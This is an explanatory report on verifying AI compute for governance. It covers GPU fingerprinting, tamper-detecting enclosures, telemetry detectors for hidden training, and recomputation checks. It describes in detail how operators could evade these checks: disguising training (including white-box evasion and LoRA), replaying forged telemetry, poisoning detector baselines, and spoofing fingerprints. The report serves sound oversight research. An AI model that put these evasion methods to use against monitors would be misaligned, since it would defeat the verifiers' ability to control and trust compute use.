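Tee, a researcher at Pivotal Research, and Happel, of the tamper-detection startup TamperSec, tried to remove the need for a secret key. Their scheme relies on the small differences that manufacturing leaves between GPUs of the same model. Someone runs a program on each chip before its sale and records the output as a fingerprint. Later, a landmark has the chip run the program again, times the reply, and compares the new fingerprint with the record.

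The program records the order in which a GPU's many parallel processing units reach a shared counter. In each round, one thread (a single sequence of instructions) on each unit waits for a short, varying delay, then reads the counter and adds one to it. Threads that arrive earlier read lower numbers. The order of arrival differs from chip to chip, so the numbers from many rounds together form a fingerprint.

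The landmark also sends a seed, a number that determines which threads take part and how long they wait. Each seed produces a different fingerprint, so a fresh seed stops the owner from replaying an old answer, as the random number does in the signing-server example. The seeds must be unpredictable, and there must be too many for the owner to try them all in advance.

Every seed the verifier plans to use has to be registered before the chip is sold. Tee and Happel used eight registration runs per seed, at about 2.9 seconds per run. At that rate, registering enough seeds for daily checks over five years would take almost 12 hours per chip. Weekly checks would take about 1.7 hours.

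They tested the program on 24 Nvidia H200 GPUs rented through the cloud marketplace vast.ai. They ran it ten times on each GPU with each of two seeds, 480 runs in total. For each GPU and seed, they treated eight runs as the registered record and the other two as later checks. They matched each check to the closest registered fingerprint with the same seed, measuring closeness by the sum of the differences between the two lists of numbers. They averaged the results over the possible ways to divide the runs.

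A single run identified the right GPU 98.8 percent of the time. Using two runs and keeping the better match raised accuracy to 100 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 98.5 to 100 percent. In another test, on eight GPUs and 16 seeds, different seeds produced clearly different fingerprints.

The work is strong on openness because Tee and Happel published their code and data, so outsiders can repeat the analysis and try to break the method. But they developed the program by trial and error, since Nvidia keeps secret how its GPUs work internally. No theory predicts how different two H200s should be, so the size of the experiment is especially important.

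The test was also easier than a real check. Every GPU in it had a registered fingerprint, and the program only had to pick the closest of 24. A landmark would have to compare the answer with the fingerprint of one expected chip and apply a limit on how much the two can differ. Genuine chips will fail if the limit is too strict, because runs on the same GPU sometimes differ a lot, but another GPU might pass if it is too loose. The experiment did not set such a limit or include a GPU from outside the registered group.

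It also did not measure location, which a run time of 2.9 seconds makes difficult. The landmark has to subtract the computing time from the total to find the travel time. An owner who made the program finish 5 percent sooner, perhaps by overclocking the GPU (running it above its normal speed), would save 145 ms. Light needs less time than that to reach the far side of the Earth and return, so if the faster GPU still produced the same fingerprint, it could be anywhere on Earth. Locating a chip to within 500 km would require knowing the computing time to within about 3.3 ms, or roughly 0.1 percent.

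It is also unclear how long a fingerprint lasts, and an export regulator would need to recognize a chip for years. Tee and Happel say that future tests should cover transport, power cycling and different temperatures. An earlier method called DrawnApart, which fingerprinted GPUs through web browsers, gives some reason for caution. According to Bitdefender, its developers tested it on 2,550 devices and found that adding it to an existing tracking method extended the average tracking time from 17.5 days to 28. Browser tracking can fail for reasons unrelated to the GPU, so this result doesn't predict how long H200 fingerprints will last.

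### From 24 GPUs to a fleet

A test with no errors doesn't show that the error rate is zero. If the true error rate is *p*, the probability of getting *n* independent trials right in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The highest rate that is still plausible at 95 percent confidence makes this probability 0.05. For small *p*, the solution is approximately

*p* = 3 / *n*.

Thirty trials without an error therefore leave room for an error rate of 10 percent.

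The right value of *n* for this experiment depends on the question. The reported interval roughly matches what 240 independent pairs of runs would give (five pairs for each of two seeds on each of 24 GPUs). With *n* = 240, the error rate could be as high as 1.25 percent, or 1.5 percent under the slightly stricter calculation used for the published interval. Using *n* = 240 is reasonable if the question is how reliably the program can recognize these 24 GPUs again.

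A regulator would want to know about H200s in general. Ten runs on one GPU provide little evidence about whether another GPU has a distinctive fingerprint, so the number of independent examples is closer to 24. The error rate could then be as high as 3/24, or 12.5 percent. The table shows what these limits would mean for a fleet.

| Independent trials with no errors | Highest plausible error rate | Errors in 10,000 checks at that rate |
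|---|---|---|
| 24 | 12.5% | 1,250 |
| 30 | 10% | 1,000 |
| 240 | 1.25% | 125 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |

These are upper limits, and the true rate could be far lower. But the limits assume that the tested GPUs are typical of the fleet, and all 24 came from a single marketplace. The risk of confusing two chips also grows with the size of the fleet, because 24 GPUs form 276 possible pairs and 10,000 form about 50 million. Tee and Happel expect that larger groups will need more fingerprints per chip.

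A larger sample doesn't help much against a cheating owner, who can choose which case to exploit. An owner with 10,000 GPUs could search for two with nearly identical fingerprints and use one to answer for the other, as long as they also matched on seeds the owner had not seen. A more capable owner might build a model of the GPU that predicts its answers fast enough to meet the deadline. Tee and Happel expect that ruling this out would take several rounds of red-teaming, and they would like help from people who know the chips' internal workings.

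They also suggest developing many different fingerprinting programs, so that a cheater who has beaten the known ones can't be sure of beating the next. But each program needs a registered fingerprint from every chip, so the verifier would have to prepare the reserve programs before the chips are sold or get trusted access to them again later.

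## Tamper-detecting enclosures: TamperSec and the question of physical access

Location checks, model leases and signed attestations all fail if the owner can extract a key from a chip. Of the five questions, the one about physical access is the hardest to answer well. A startup can publish its code, hire auditors, write down its threat model and rent a cluster. But to show that a device withstands physical attack, it has to give working units to skilled outsiders, who need a laboratory and will destroy some of the units. Flaws found this way are also hard to fix, because someone has to replace the weak seal or circuit in every device, whereas builders can often patch software on all machines overnight.

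### What the chipmakers promise

Many verification schemes start with a TEE from one of three companies. *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (Goodin, 2025) lists the main products as Nvidia's Confidential Compute, AMD's SEV-SNP, and Intel's SGX and TDX. The companies promise that protected data and programs can't be viewed or tampered with, even if an attacker has taken over the operating system's kernel. This suits a cloud customer who worries about hackers but trusts the cloud company to physically secure the servers.

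Goodin reports that all three chipmakers exclude physical attacks from their threat models. Other companies are less careful and claim more protection than the chipmakers promise. For example, RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* repeats a statement by Vaultody, a custodian of digital assets, that hardware enclaves are "tamper-proof against physical access."

In October 2025, researchers reported that inexpensive physical attacks had defeated the current TEE protections of all three companies. The vendors consider such attacks out of scope, so the results don't contradict their security claims. A cloud customer might accept that exclusion if the data center is well guarded, but because the guards work for the prover, a regulator can't.

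The low cost also means that an ordinary company can afford a physical attack and repeat it on many servers. Ansari had expected commercial firms to attack mostly through software, and left selective physical attacks to better-resourced groups. Petrie and Aarne had suggested that TEEs might be secure enough for domestic regulation, since a company would struggle to hide a major effort to break them. That argument is weaker for attacks that take less effort. A builder who relies on a TEE in the prover's own building therefore needs inspectors in the room, a barrier around the machine, or both.

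### How an enclosure works

A tamper-detecting enclosure is a box with sensors in its walls or inside it. It can surround one chip, a circuit board, a server or a whole rack. Baker and colleagues consider sealing an entire server, which would put the tamper protection in its case instead of on the chip.

The basic sequence is the same at any size:

1. Someone closes the enclosure and records the sensors' readings. These are the baseline.
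2. The sensors keep measuring while the machine works. A battery keeps them running if the power goes off.
3. A small controller compares each new reading with the baseline.
4. If the difference passes a set limit, the controller responds, for example by erasing the signing key.

Without the key, the chip can no longer sign attestations. Petrie and Aarne suggest having every device frequently send an "all OK" signal, so that the verifier knows to investigate any device that stops sending it.

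In the FlexHEG design described in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), the detection and response circuits are separate from the monitoring processor, so that nobody can trigger them remotely. This protects the owner from a hacker or hostile government, who could otherwise wipe the keys of a whole data center at once.

A common type of sensor is a long, thin conductor that winds back and forth through the enclosure's wall. Drilling through the wall breaks or disturbs the conductor, which changes its electrical resistance or capacitance. Other sensors measure light, temperature, voltage or pressure. Each type detects a particular kind of attack, according to *Toward Autonomous Physical Security Defenses Using Machine Learning*, so an enclosure needs several. Petrie and Aarne propose a network of sensors that can each trigger the response independently. An attacker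 then can't prevent the response by disabling a single part, but there are also more possible sources of false alarms.

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* describes another approach, which needs no battery. Important data are encrypted with a key that the device computes from measurements of its enclosure. If someone damages the enclosure while the machine is off, the next measurement gives a different key and the data stay encrypted. Petrie and Aarne caution that computing the key can take seconds, which may be too slow to stop some attacks on a running machine. They would combine this method with active sensors that respond in roughly a millisecond.

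*Anti-Tamper Radio* (2021) describes an enclosure sensor and reports a test of it. Antennas send radio waves through a computer case and record the pattern that arrives after the waves bounce around inside. A new object in the case changes the pattern. The researchers tried the sensor in an empty aluminum box, 60 by 31 by 11 cm, and in a working server. They drilled a grid of small holes in each lid (416 in the box's) and pushed metal needles through them to simulate tampering in a way that others could repeat.

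This is a much better basis for judging a design than a product description, but the test is limited. Petrie and Aarne point out that it used only metal probes. The design also assumed that attackers could not predict how their tampering would affect the signal. *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection* (2025) challenges this assumption, because an attacker might copy or simulate the inside of the case and practice on it. This objection is especially serious for AI hardware, because a prover with thousands of nearly identical servers already has plenty to practice on. The follow-up work adds a surface that can change how it reflects radio waves, which in principle lets the defender vary the pattern the attacker has to imitate.

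### False alarms and missed intrusions

The builders have to decide how large a change should trigger the response. A lower threshold catches smaller intrusions but causes more false alarms from ordinary disturbances.

A large data center needs a high limit because it makes so many comparisons. If 10,000 enclosures each compare their readings with the baseline once a second, the site makes 864 million comparisons a day. For the site to average one false alarm a day, the chance of a false alarm in each comparison has to be about 1.2 in a billion. If normal readings scatter around the baseline in a bell curve with standard deviation *σ*, the limit has to be about 6*σ*.

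An intrusion that shifts the readings by 6*σ* has about an even chance of triggering the alarm at each comparison, so the enclosure would probably catch it within seconds. One that shifts them by 3*σ* has only about an 8 percent chance of triggering the alarm in its first minute. If the normal scatter doubles, the limit has to double too, and an intrusion then has to shift the readings twice as far to be caught as quickly.

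Averaging reduces random noise: the average of 100 independent readings varies only a tenth as much as a single reading, so the builders can set a lower limit. But collecting 100 readings at one per second takes 100 seconds, and an attacker may need less time to get the key. Averaging also does little to remove changes that last for minutes or hours, such as a rise in temperature.

#### Heat and vibration

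The radio researchers started with an empty box to limit the effects of moving fans, temperature changes and electromagnetic interference from a running computer, all of which are present in an AI data center. Copper's electrical resistance rises by about 0.4 percent per degree Celsius, so if a copper mesh warms by 20 degrees when a job starts, its resistance will rise by about 8 percent without anyone touching it. Large training jobs start and stop on thousands of chips at once, so they could trigger many false alarms at the same time.

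Builders can measure the temperature and correct for it, or let the baseline follow slow changes. A cheating owner could try to exploit either correction, because the owner controls the cooling and the workload. A baseline that adapts to slow temperature changes might also adapt to a slow intrusion. Tests therefore have to include an operator who deliberately creates difficult conditions, as well as a server that runs hot.

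#### Cooling

An Nvidia B200 chip gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, about as much as a small electric heater, and that heat has to get out of the enclosure. Petrie and Aarne describe two places to put the enclosure's wall. It can go between the chip and its cooling plate, where it has to be very thin and conduct heat very well, or around both, in which case air or liquid has to pass through it.

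An attacker could insert tools through the enclosure's air openings. Petrie and Aarne suggest filling these openings with a metalized foam that blocks any straight path inside and whose shape the radio sensor can check. For liquid cooling, they suggest a closed loop inside the enclosure that passes its heat to a second loop outside. Both are design ideas, and each would need its own test with the cooling running at full power.

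#### Maintenance

A larger enclosure is easier to build because it doesn't have to fit closely around a particular chip, but it contains more parts that can fail. Cankaya and colleagues calculate from Meta's Llama 3 training run that a GPU cluster has about one unexpected failure for every 50,000 hours of GPU use. If that rate roughly holds, a sealed server with eight GPUs would have a failure about every 260 days, and a sealed rack with 72 would have one about every 29 days, or about 63 over five years.

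Restarting the machine may fix many of these failures, but some will need a technician. Petrie and Aarne suggest instead putting spare chips in the enclosure and leaving the broken ones in place. This is easier in a rack where every chip connects to a central switch than in a grid of chips that pass data to their neighbors, because one dead chip in a grid disrupts the routes around it.

If a technician opens the enclosure, someone has to record a new baseline afterward. That baseline will include anything the technician added or altered inside, so the sensors will not report it. The verifier therefore needs to attend the repair or inspect the machine before it is closed. The same applies to the first baseline, because if the prover seals and measures the enclosure alone, later readings can only show that nothing has changed since the prover finished.

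#### What happens after an alarm

An operator can tolerate more false alarms when each one causes less disruption. Thales' *Tamper Protection* describes a mild response in the company's Luna hardware security modules, which store cryptographic keys. After a tamper event, the module locks until the appropriate authority clears the event or someone resets the module. That authority can work for the owner in a bank, but in governance hardware it has to be the verifier, and the owner must not be able to bypass the lock by resetting the module.

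| Response | Cost of a false alarm | Limit against a cheating owner |
|---|---|---|
| Record the event | An inspection | Does nothing until an inspector arrives |
| Lock the device | Lost computing time until the verifier unlocks it | Fails if the owner can clear the lock |
| Erase the keys | The verifier has to inspect the chip and register a new key | The chip may still compute without signing anything |
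| Disable the chip permanently | A lost chip | Has to finish before the attacker can stop it |

Treaty verification can rely on erased keys or a record of tampering, but treaty enforcement needs the chip to stop working. A false alarm therefore does the most harm in enforcement, which also faces the attackers most likely to find an intrusion small enough to stay below the detection threshold.

### What TamperSec has shown

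TamperSec is trying to turn this kind of enclosure into a product for AI hardware. Its founder, Jonathan Happel, also worked on the GPU fingerprinting experiment. In a job advertisement, TamperSec said that its product "prevents nanometer modifications at AI chips" and so stops attackers from extracting data, stealing model weights or disabling governance features on the chip.

The word "nanometer" probably refers to the size of the attacker's changes. A LessWrong page that carries TamperSec's advertisement also lists a separate comment about modifying chips. According to the comment, the smallest features on an Nvidia H100 are 9 to 12 nanometers (a figure attributed to the chatbot Claude), and existing laboratory equipment can make edits as small as about 7 nanometers. An enclosure doesn't need to sense anything that small, because the attacker has to get through its wall before editing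 the chip, and even a 1-millimeter hole is about 100,000 times as wide as those features.

On this reading, the claim is plausible, but it leaves out the figures a verifier needs: the smallest opening the enclosure detects, how often it misses one, how quickly it responds and how often it raises a false alarm. "Prevents" is also a strong word for a device that relies on sensors. Sensors detect an intrusion, but the enclosure prevents the modification only if its response finishes before the modification does.

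In the advertisement, TamperSec sought an electronic engineer to design sensor layers, networks of conductive traces and shielding, and to test them under heat and electromagnetic interference. It also sought a business lead to identify early adopters and set up pilot programs. These are sensible priorities, and the tests address the right problems. The two roles also suggest that, at the time, the company was still developing the enclosure and looking for its first customers.

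References to TamperSec in research papers can make the evidence look stronger than it is. Cankaya and colleagues include "tamper-proof enclosures for accelerators" in a list of proposed solutions and cite "Happel, 2026," which leads to TamperSec's home page, not a technical paper. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites TamperSec in an entry on tamper-evident chips and rates their feasibility as high, with a timescale of one to five years. That entry also covers video surveillance and ordinary seals, so the rating is not a judgment on TamperSec's product. The paper also warns that such measures help to detect violators but do not prevent tampering on their own.

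There seems to be no published design or test report for TamperSec's enclosure, and no named outside tester or installation. Happel (2026) provides none of these. The company may share test results privately. Hardware-security firms often keep their designs secret, and Petrie and Aarne note that even makers of the strongest commercial enclosures commonly do so. But a treaty verifier could not rely on a secret design from a supplier it doesn't control.

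Unlike the three chipmakers, TamperSec puts physical access in scope. It also states the attacker's goal, but not the attacker's budget, equipment or time. On the public evidence, its answers to the other questions are weak, and its answer on physical access is supported only by the company's own claims.

A useful test would be large but possible. One false alarm a day among 10,000 enclosures means one per enclosure every 10,000 days. By the *p* = 3/*n* rule used for the GPU fingerprints, showing with 95 percent confidence that the rate is no higher than this takes 30,000 enclosure-days without a false alarm, or about ten months with 100 enclosures in working servers. To show that the enclosure misses no more than 1 percent of a certain kind of intrusion, testers would need to attempt about 300 and have it detect them all. Both tests would have to use the same alarm limit, or the builders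 could set it high to avoid false alarms in the first and low to avoid misses in the second.

Even then, the second result would cover only the kinds of intrusion the testers tried. An outside team that chooses its own attacks would have to look for others. Petrie and Aarne conclude from the public literature that states can probably bypass the best existing enclosures, though with great difficulty. They could not estimate what each additional device would cost such an attacker, so a red team should report the time and money it spent on its tenth unit as well as its first.

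### Two thinner claims

A team in the network of Protocol Labs, a technology company, says it is designing open, tamper-proof computing hardware that could enforce policies such as export controls or safety evaluations. It hopes to make servers that stay secure even if a hacker has physical access, and hardware that disables itself after a violation. It reports having demonstrated prototypes at the AI Security Forum and other venues and raised philanthropic seed funding.

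A demonstration at an event is evidence that the team had something to present, but it doesn't show which of the planned functions worked, whether the prototype had an enclosure, or whether anyone in the audience was allowed to attack it. The team's commitment to open designs could eventually make its work easier to check than TamperSec's, but it would first have to release a design with a version number and a report on what the prototype did.

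The other claim concerns only the response to tampering. *Thwarting Key Extraction and Supply Chain attacks by Detonating GPUs* (2025), the abstract of a talk at the security conference BSides Las Vegas, argues that physically destroying a GPU protects its secrets better than erasing them. The speaker called his method "suitable for immediate deployment in secure computing environments."

The evidence for this was eight destruction trials on the P100, an older Nvidia GPU. Three were ineffective or had unclear results. The speaker changed the setup each time, so each successful setup was tried only once. At 95 percent confidence, one success in one attempt is compatible with a true failure rate as high as 95 percent. The trials do show that the method can destroy a GPU, and the abstract lists the failures as well as the successes, which is more than TamperSec has published.

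None of the trials tested whether the device would respond to an actual intrusion. The speaker left containment, safety certification and the connection to a tamper-detection system to future work. Without a detector, the false-alarm rate can't be measured, and a false alarm would destroy an expensive chip and might endanger a technician. "Immediate deployment" is therefore wrong for a data center, where the destruction mechanism would need a reliable detector and a safety certificate before anyone could install it.

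## One detector, different attackers: recognising training from GPU telemetry

Even a perfect enclosure would only stop the owner from altering a chip, not from using it for something an agreement forbids. For example, a treaty might let a data center run finished models (inference) but not train new ones, and the verifier would have to tell the two apart without seeing the owner's data. In 2024, *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* listed as an open problem how to do this reliably when customers disguise their work.

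Robi Rahman of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, and Sabiha Tajdari of the University of Virginia have since run the kind of systematic test against evasion that Ansari found missing. Their paper, *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026), describes a research prototype, not a product. But any startup that builds a power or telemetry monitor, including Lucid Computing with its planned power measurements, will also have to establish how much the monitor's accuracy depends on who is trying to fool it.

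### How the detector works

Nvidia's GPUs report their condition through a software library called NVML. Rahman and Tajdari read nine values from it once a second, including power draw, temperature, memory use and how busy the processor is. None of these values reveals a model's weights or data, and reading them does not measurably slow the GPU.

Training leaves a pattern in these values because it has more stages than inference. In both, the GPU runs data forward through the model, but in training it also works backward to calculate how each weight should change, and then updates the weights. The detector divides the telemetry into windows, usually 30 seconds long, and calculates 166 summary figures for each, such as average power and how regularly the power rises and falls. A random forest, a set of decision trees that vote, then classifies the window.

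The data came from 1,404 runs, totalling about 117 GPU-hours, on nine GPU models ranging from a laptop card to Nvidia's B200. Of these runs, 867 were training, including 421 that were disguised. The rest were inference or other work, such as video rendering and cryptocurrency mining.

Rahman and Tajdari acted as both evader and defender for five rounds. In each round, they designed disguises to exploit the detector's weaknesses, measured how often it caught them, and retrained it on the new examples. The five rounds produced 20 families of evasion. In the fifth, they also let the evader examine the inner workings of the fourth-round detector, which security researchers call a white-box attack. An evader with this access is an *informed* evader.

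### What the percentages measure

The table compares the headline result, 98.2 percent accuracy, with the results for the informed evader, who tried to hide two kinds of fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning can change all of a model's weights. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) trains a small set of added weights and needs fewer computing resources.

| Test | What the detector had trained on | Result |
|---|---|---|
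| All recorded work, honest and disguised | Other runs, usually including the same kinds of work | 98.2% of windows classified correctly |
| Informed evader against the version it had studied | Evasions from earlier rounds | 6–100% detected, depending on the evasion |
| Informed evader's full fine-tuning, against a retrained version | Other evasions, but not this family | 87.4% detected |
| Informed evader's LoRA fine-tuning, against a retrained version | Other evasions, but not this family | 42.6% detected |
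| Informed evader against a version retrained on its evasions | The same evasions | 100% detected |

The 98.2 percent and 42.6 percent figures are not directly comparable because the higher one includes inference and other permitted work, for which the correct answer is "not training," while the lower one covers only disguised training. The higher figure also comes from a detector that had usually trained on other examples of the same disguises. When Rahman and Tajdari left each family out of the training data in turn, the average across all 20 families was 92.2 percent. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) mistakenly gives 98.2 percent as that average.

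It is also hard to know how much of the drop to 42.6 percent is due to the evader's knowledge. LoRA itself probably explains part of it. The informed evader did far worse with full fine-tuning, where the figure was 87.4 percent, almost the same as the 87.3 percent for a third-round family designed without access to the detector's internals. Gargiulo and Kulp, who used a different sensor and a fixed set of four evasions, also found disguised LoRA the hardest to detect. The 42.6 percent is also rough, since it is the average of only three variants.

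The 42.6 percent figure is too optimistic, though, if the evader has a copy of the detector in use. Rahman and Tajdari measured it on a later version than the fourth-round one the evader had studied. Against the fourth-round version, the evader's best method escaped detection 94 percent of the time.

An evader doesn't always need inside knowledge. The detector caught one first-round family only 59.1 percent of the time when that family was missing from its training data. It did much better on training spread over several GPUs, catching at least 99.6 percent of every unfamiliar family. This is encouraging, because developers train the largest models on thousands of chips. But none of the four multi-GPU families came from the informed evader, so the experiment did not test the strongest attacker on the kind of training that regulators worry about most. It also never used more than eight GPUs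 at once. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) covers a whole data center, but its power traces come from a mathematical model.

The detector also classified 3.06 percent of the windows without training as training. If that rate held, 10,000 GPUs doing only permitted work, each checked every 30 seconds, would produce about 880,000 false alarms a day. A verifier would have to require stronger evidence or several suspicious windows in a row before acting, which would make brief or well-disguised training easier to hide.

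### When both sides can read the detector

Rahman and Tajdari regard the informed evader as an extreme case, "a disaster scenario for governance" equivalent to a developer infiltrating the agency and stealing the detector. This view is reasonable for domestic oversight, where a regulator could keep its trained detector secret.

Under a treaty, the evader would normally know how the detector works without having to steal it. Two states that distrust each other would both insist on inspecting the detector, one to rule out spying and false accusations and the other to rule out a planted blind spot. Even if the states tried to keep the detector secret, it might not stay secret for long. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a proposal for verifying AI agreements, assumes that both parties are states with the most advanced hacking abilities in the world.

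Retraining does not solve this problem if both states receive every update. After retraining, the detector caught all the known evasions, but the evader could then study the new version and look for a new evasion. Rahman and Tajdari leave open whether more rounds of retraining would make the detector more resistant to informed evaders, or whether an evader with access to it could always evade it.

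#### Secret sampling times

One proposed remedy is to publish the method and keep only the sampling times secret, much as cryptographers publish an encryption algorithm and keep the key secret. An evader could then study the detector but would not know which minutes of telemetry the verifier would examine.

Keeping the sampling times secret would stop an owner who trains only when nobody is checking. It would also weaken any evasion that depends on knowing when a measurement window begins. But it does little against a disguise that runs all the time. An informed evader can test the disguise on its own copy of the detector until it passes in almost any window, so it doesn't matter which windows the verifier picks. NVML readings are also so easy to collect that the verifier could examine every window, and then there would be no sampling times to hide.

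Suppose each check has a 43 percent chance of catching the evader. If the checks are independent, the chance that five of them catch the evader at least once is

1 − (1 − 0.43)^5 ≈ 0.94,

or 94 percent. Secret, well-spaced checks might come close to this if the detector misses training because of random variation in the telemetry.

But the detector could also average 43 percent if some disguises work better than others. Suppose half of all disguises always work, and the detector catches the other half 86 percent of the time. The average is still 43 percent, but five checks catch the evader only about 50 percent of the time, and more checks cannot raise that above 50 percent. In the extreme case, 57 percent of disguises always work and the rest always fail, so five checks are no better than one. An informed evader can find out which disguises work before using them, so the chance of detection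 could be lower still.

Repeated checks also produce more false accusations. At a false-alarm rate of 3.06 percent, five independent checks would flag an honest operator at least once about 14 percent of the time.

A secret that changes the measurement might help more. For example, the verifier could choose at random from a set of published detectors that rely on different signals. The evader would then need a disguise that fools all of them, which might be impossible or might slow training too much to be worthwhile. Rahman and Tajdari did not test this.

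The four disguises that Gargiulo and Kulp tried reduced training speed by 28 to 69 percent compared with ordinary full fine-tuning. At the upper end, the same training would take more than three times as long. Rahman and Tajdari argue that slowdowns like this make evasion uneconomic for the largest models. That may deter a company, but a state that expects a military advantage might accept the delay.

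### Who supplies the readings

All these results assume the telemetry is genuine. Rahman and Tajdari consider two kinds of evader. The first is a customer who rents GPUs from a cloud provider and controls only the programs running on them. The provider can itself read the telemetry, so the assumption is reasonable if the provider is honest.

The other evader owns or operates the hardware. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, warn that whoever controls the host computer can reset, forge or suppress the GPU's counters, and that even Nvidia's H100 has no sealed log. An operator could record an hour of telemetry from real inference and replay it while the GPU trains a model. Improving the detector would not help, because it would be receiving real inference data.

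Rahman and Tajdari acknowledge this limit and say that a deployed system would need protected hardware for reading the counters, telemetry signatures that also prevent replay, and a secure startup process that stops the operator from replacing the monitoring software. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) write in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* that the protected read paths and verified monitoring firmware do not yet exist. The prototype therefore clearly answers the question about the attacker, but it assumes no physical access and ran only on test jobs.

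#### Measuring from outside

The verifier could instead attach its own sensor to the power supply. Rahman and Tajdari tried a simple version with a smart plug on one desktop computer. For ordinary work, the plug's readings and the GPU's own power readings mostly rose and fell together. Some disguises put a heavy load on the CPU, which the plug measured but NVML does not. An operator who forged the GPU's counters would have to make them agree with the outside meter.

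Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200. From five-second recordings, their detector separated training, inference and other work with 97 percent accuracy on models it had not trained on. It caught at least 99 percent of training disguised in three unfamiliar ways, but only 48 to 88 percent of disguised LoRA, depending on the model. They then added a rule based on the brief dip in power when the GPU updates the weights, which raised detection to at least 98 percent. This is a strong result against the disguises they tested, but they did not test an evader who had adapted to the new rule.

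*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tests whether a GPU is doing the work its operator declared, rather than whether it is training. The detector learns only from recordings of declared work and flags everything else, so it needs no examples of evasion. On one H200, it caught all 188 episodes of hidden training in a day of monitoring, after a median of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, though the GPU was idle for all but about half an hour of that time. The evader did not adapt to the detector, and the test did not include the disguised LoRA that had been hardest for the other two detectors.

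The operator can attack this method by adding training to the recordings of declared work that set the alarm threshold. Kimpson found that adding just 18 windows of training to the original 340 made the detector miss the hardest hidden run entirely. This raised no extra false alarms, so the verifier would have had no warning. The verifier must therefore be present when the operator makes the recordings, as with the baseline for a tamper-detecting enclosure, and must occasionally run hidden training of its own to check that the alarm still works.

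Even a meter that the operator can't touch has a more basic limit. Rahman and Tajdari expect energy to be the hardest signal to disguise, because training takes about three times as much energy as inference on the same amount of text. But the meter shows only the total energy,

*E* = *r*₁*C*₁ + *r*₂*C*₂ + *E*₀,

where *C*₁ and *C*₂ are the numbers of declared and hidden operations, *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the energy used per operation, and *E*₀ is overhead such as cooling. The operator can change the energy per operation through the number format, the data and the chip's voltage. Suppose an honest run could use anywhere from one to two units of energy per operation. An operator who does 100 declared operations at one unit each can do 100 hidden ones at the same cost, and the total of 200 will still look honest.

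Kimpson and colleagues measured these ranges on Nvidia A100 GPUs. In the worst case, a verifier with a perfect power meter could not rule out hidden computing equal to 1.16 times the machine's full capacity for declared work. The figure can exceed 1 because the hidden work may use a faster number format. They also found a schedule that hid at least 0.41 times that capacity without changing the total energy. The amount the verifier could not rule out fell to 0.059 times capacity under their strictest set of conditions, in which the verifier can also rerun the declared work and measure how much energy it needs.

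## From components to a working rack: Amodo Design's memory wipes and recomputation pilot

Even a perfect power meter can't rule out hidden computing, and Kimpson and colleagues got their tightest limit on it only when the verifier could also rerun the declared work. Recomputation means rerunning a sample of recorded work to check that the declared program produced it. Amodo Design, a hardware engineering firm, is building a recomputation pilot. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes the pilot as network taps and an output-checking method called DiFR on a rack of Nvidia H200 GPUs. Amodo is also testing memory wipes, which overwrite everything a machine holds so that its owner can't keep undeclared work there.

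### Record, commit, recompute

Suppose a company declares that a rack answers users' questions with an approved model and does nothing else. Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, describes a procedure for checking declarations like this:

1. The company declares the code, data and models it is using.
2. Network taps copy the traffic that enters and leaves the machines.
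3. The taps add a timestamp to each message, hash its contents and sign the result. The verifier receives the hashes, and the company keeps the contents.
4. Later, the verifier checks whether the recorded traffic fits the declaration.

Recomputation is one way to carry out the last step. The verifier picks some of the recorded questions at random. A separate server runs the approved model on them and compares the results with the recorded answers.

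The hashes commit the company to its records before it learns which ones the verifier will pick. If it later replaces a suspicious answer with an innocent one, the hash won't match. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* recommends random sampling from committed records to limit the work of checking. In its design, the taps only collect evidence, and separate servers evaluate it in a facility with no outside network connection.

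Rerunning answers can't expose work that leaves no trace in the traffic. An operator could answer every question honestly while also training a model on the same rack, and store the results on the rack's disks until there was a chance to send them out. Memory wipes would destroy those results.

### When honest answers differ

Running the same language model twice often produces different text. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the total slightly. The order depends on the type of GPU, the software and how many other requests the server is handling. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, cite a test in which 1,000 runs of one prompt gave 80 different outputs, even though the model was set to choose its most likely next token every time. (A token is a word or part of a word.)

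DiFR, short for "divergence from reference," measures whether a difference is small enough to be rounding. The model gives every possible next token a score, ℓ. The software then adds random noise, *g*, multiplied by a setting called the temperature, *T*, and picks the token with the highest total. The noise comes from a seed, so a verifier who knows the seed can generate exactly the same noise. If the verifier's copy of the model would have picked token *v*, but the company's record contains token *c*, the gap is

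*δ* = (ℓ[*v*] + *T g*[*v*]) − (ℓ[*c*] + *T g*[*c*]).

When the two tokens match, the gap is zero. Suppose the verifier's two highest totals are 5.02 and 5.01, and the company's server picked the token with 5.01. Rounding could easily explain that gap of 0.01, but a gap of 3 would suggest a different model or different settings. The verifier averages the gaps over many tokens and compares the result with averages from runs it knows were done honestly.

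The verifier checks a recorded answer by feeding all of it into the model at once, which typically processes tokens three to five times as fast as generating the answer again one token at a time.

Karvonen and colleagues tested the method on three open models with up to 30 billion parameters. They used 2,000 prompts and collected about a million tokens for each configuration. The honest runs used different GPUs and software. Each dishonest run changed one setting, for example by compressing the model's weights from 16 bits to 4, which saves a provider money but can make the answers worse.

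When an honest provider and the verifier used the same setup, more than 98 percent of tokens matched exactly. With false alarms limited to 1 percent, the method detected 4-bit compression almost perfectly within 300 tokens. Smaller changes took more tokens to detect. If the provider compressed only the cache, where the model stores intermediate results, detection typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. Generating tokens costs a few dollars per million, so checking even 5,000 tokens costs a cent or two.

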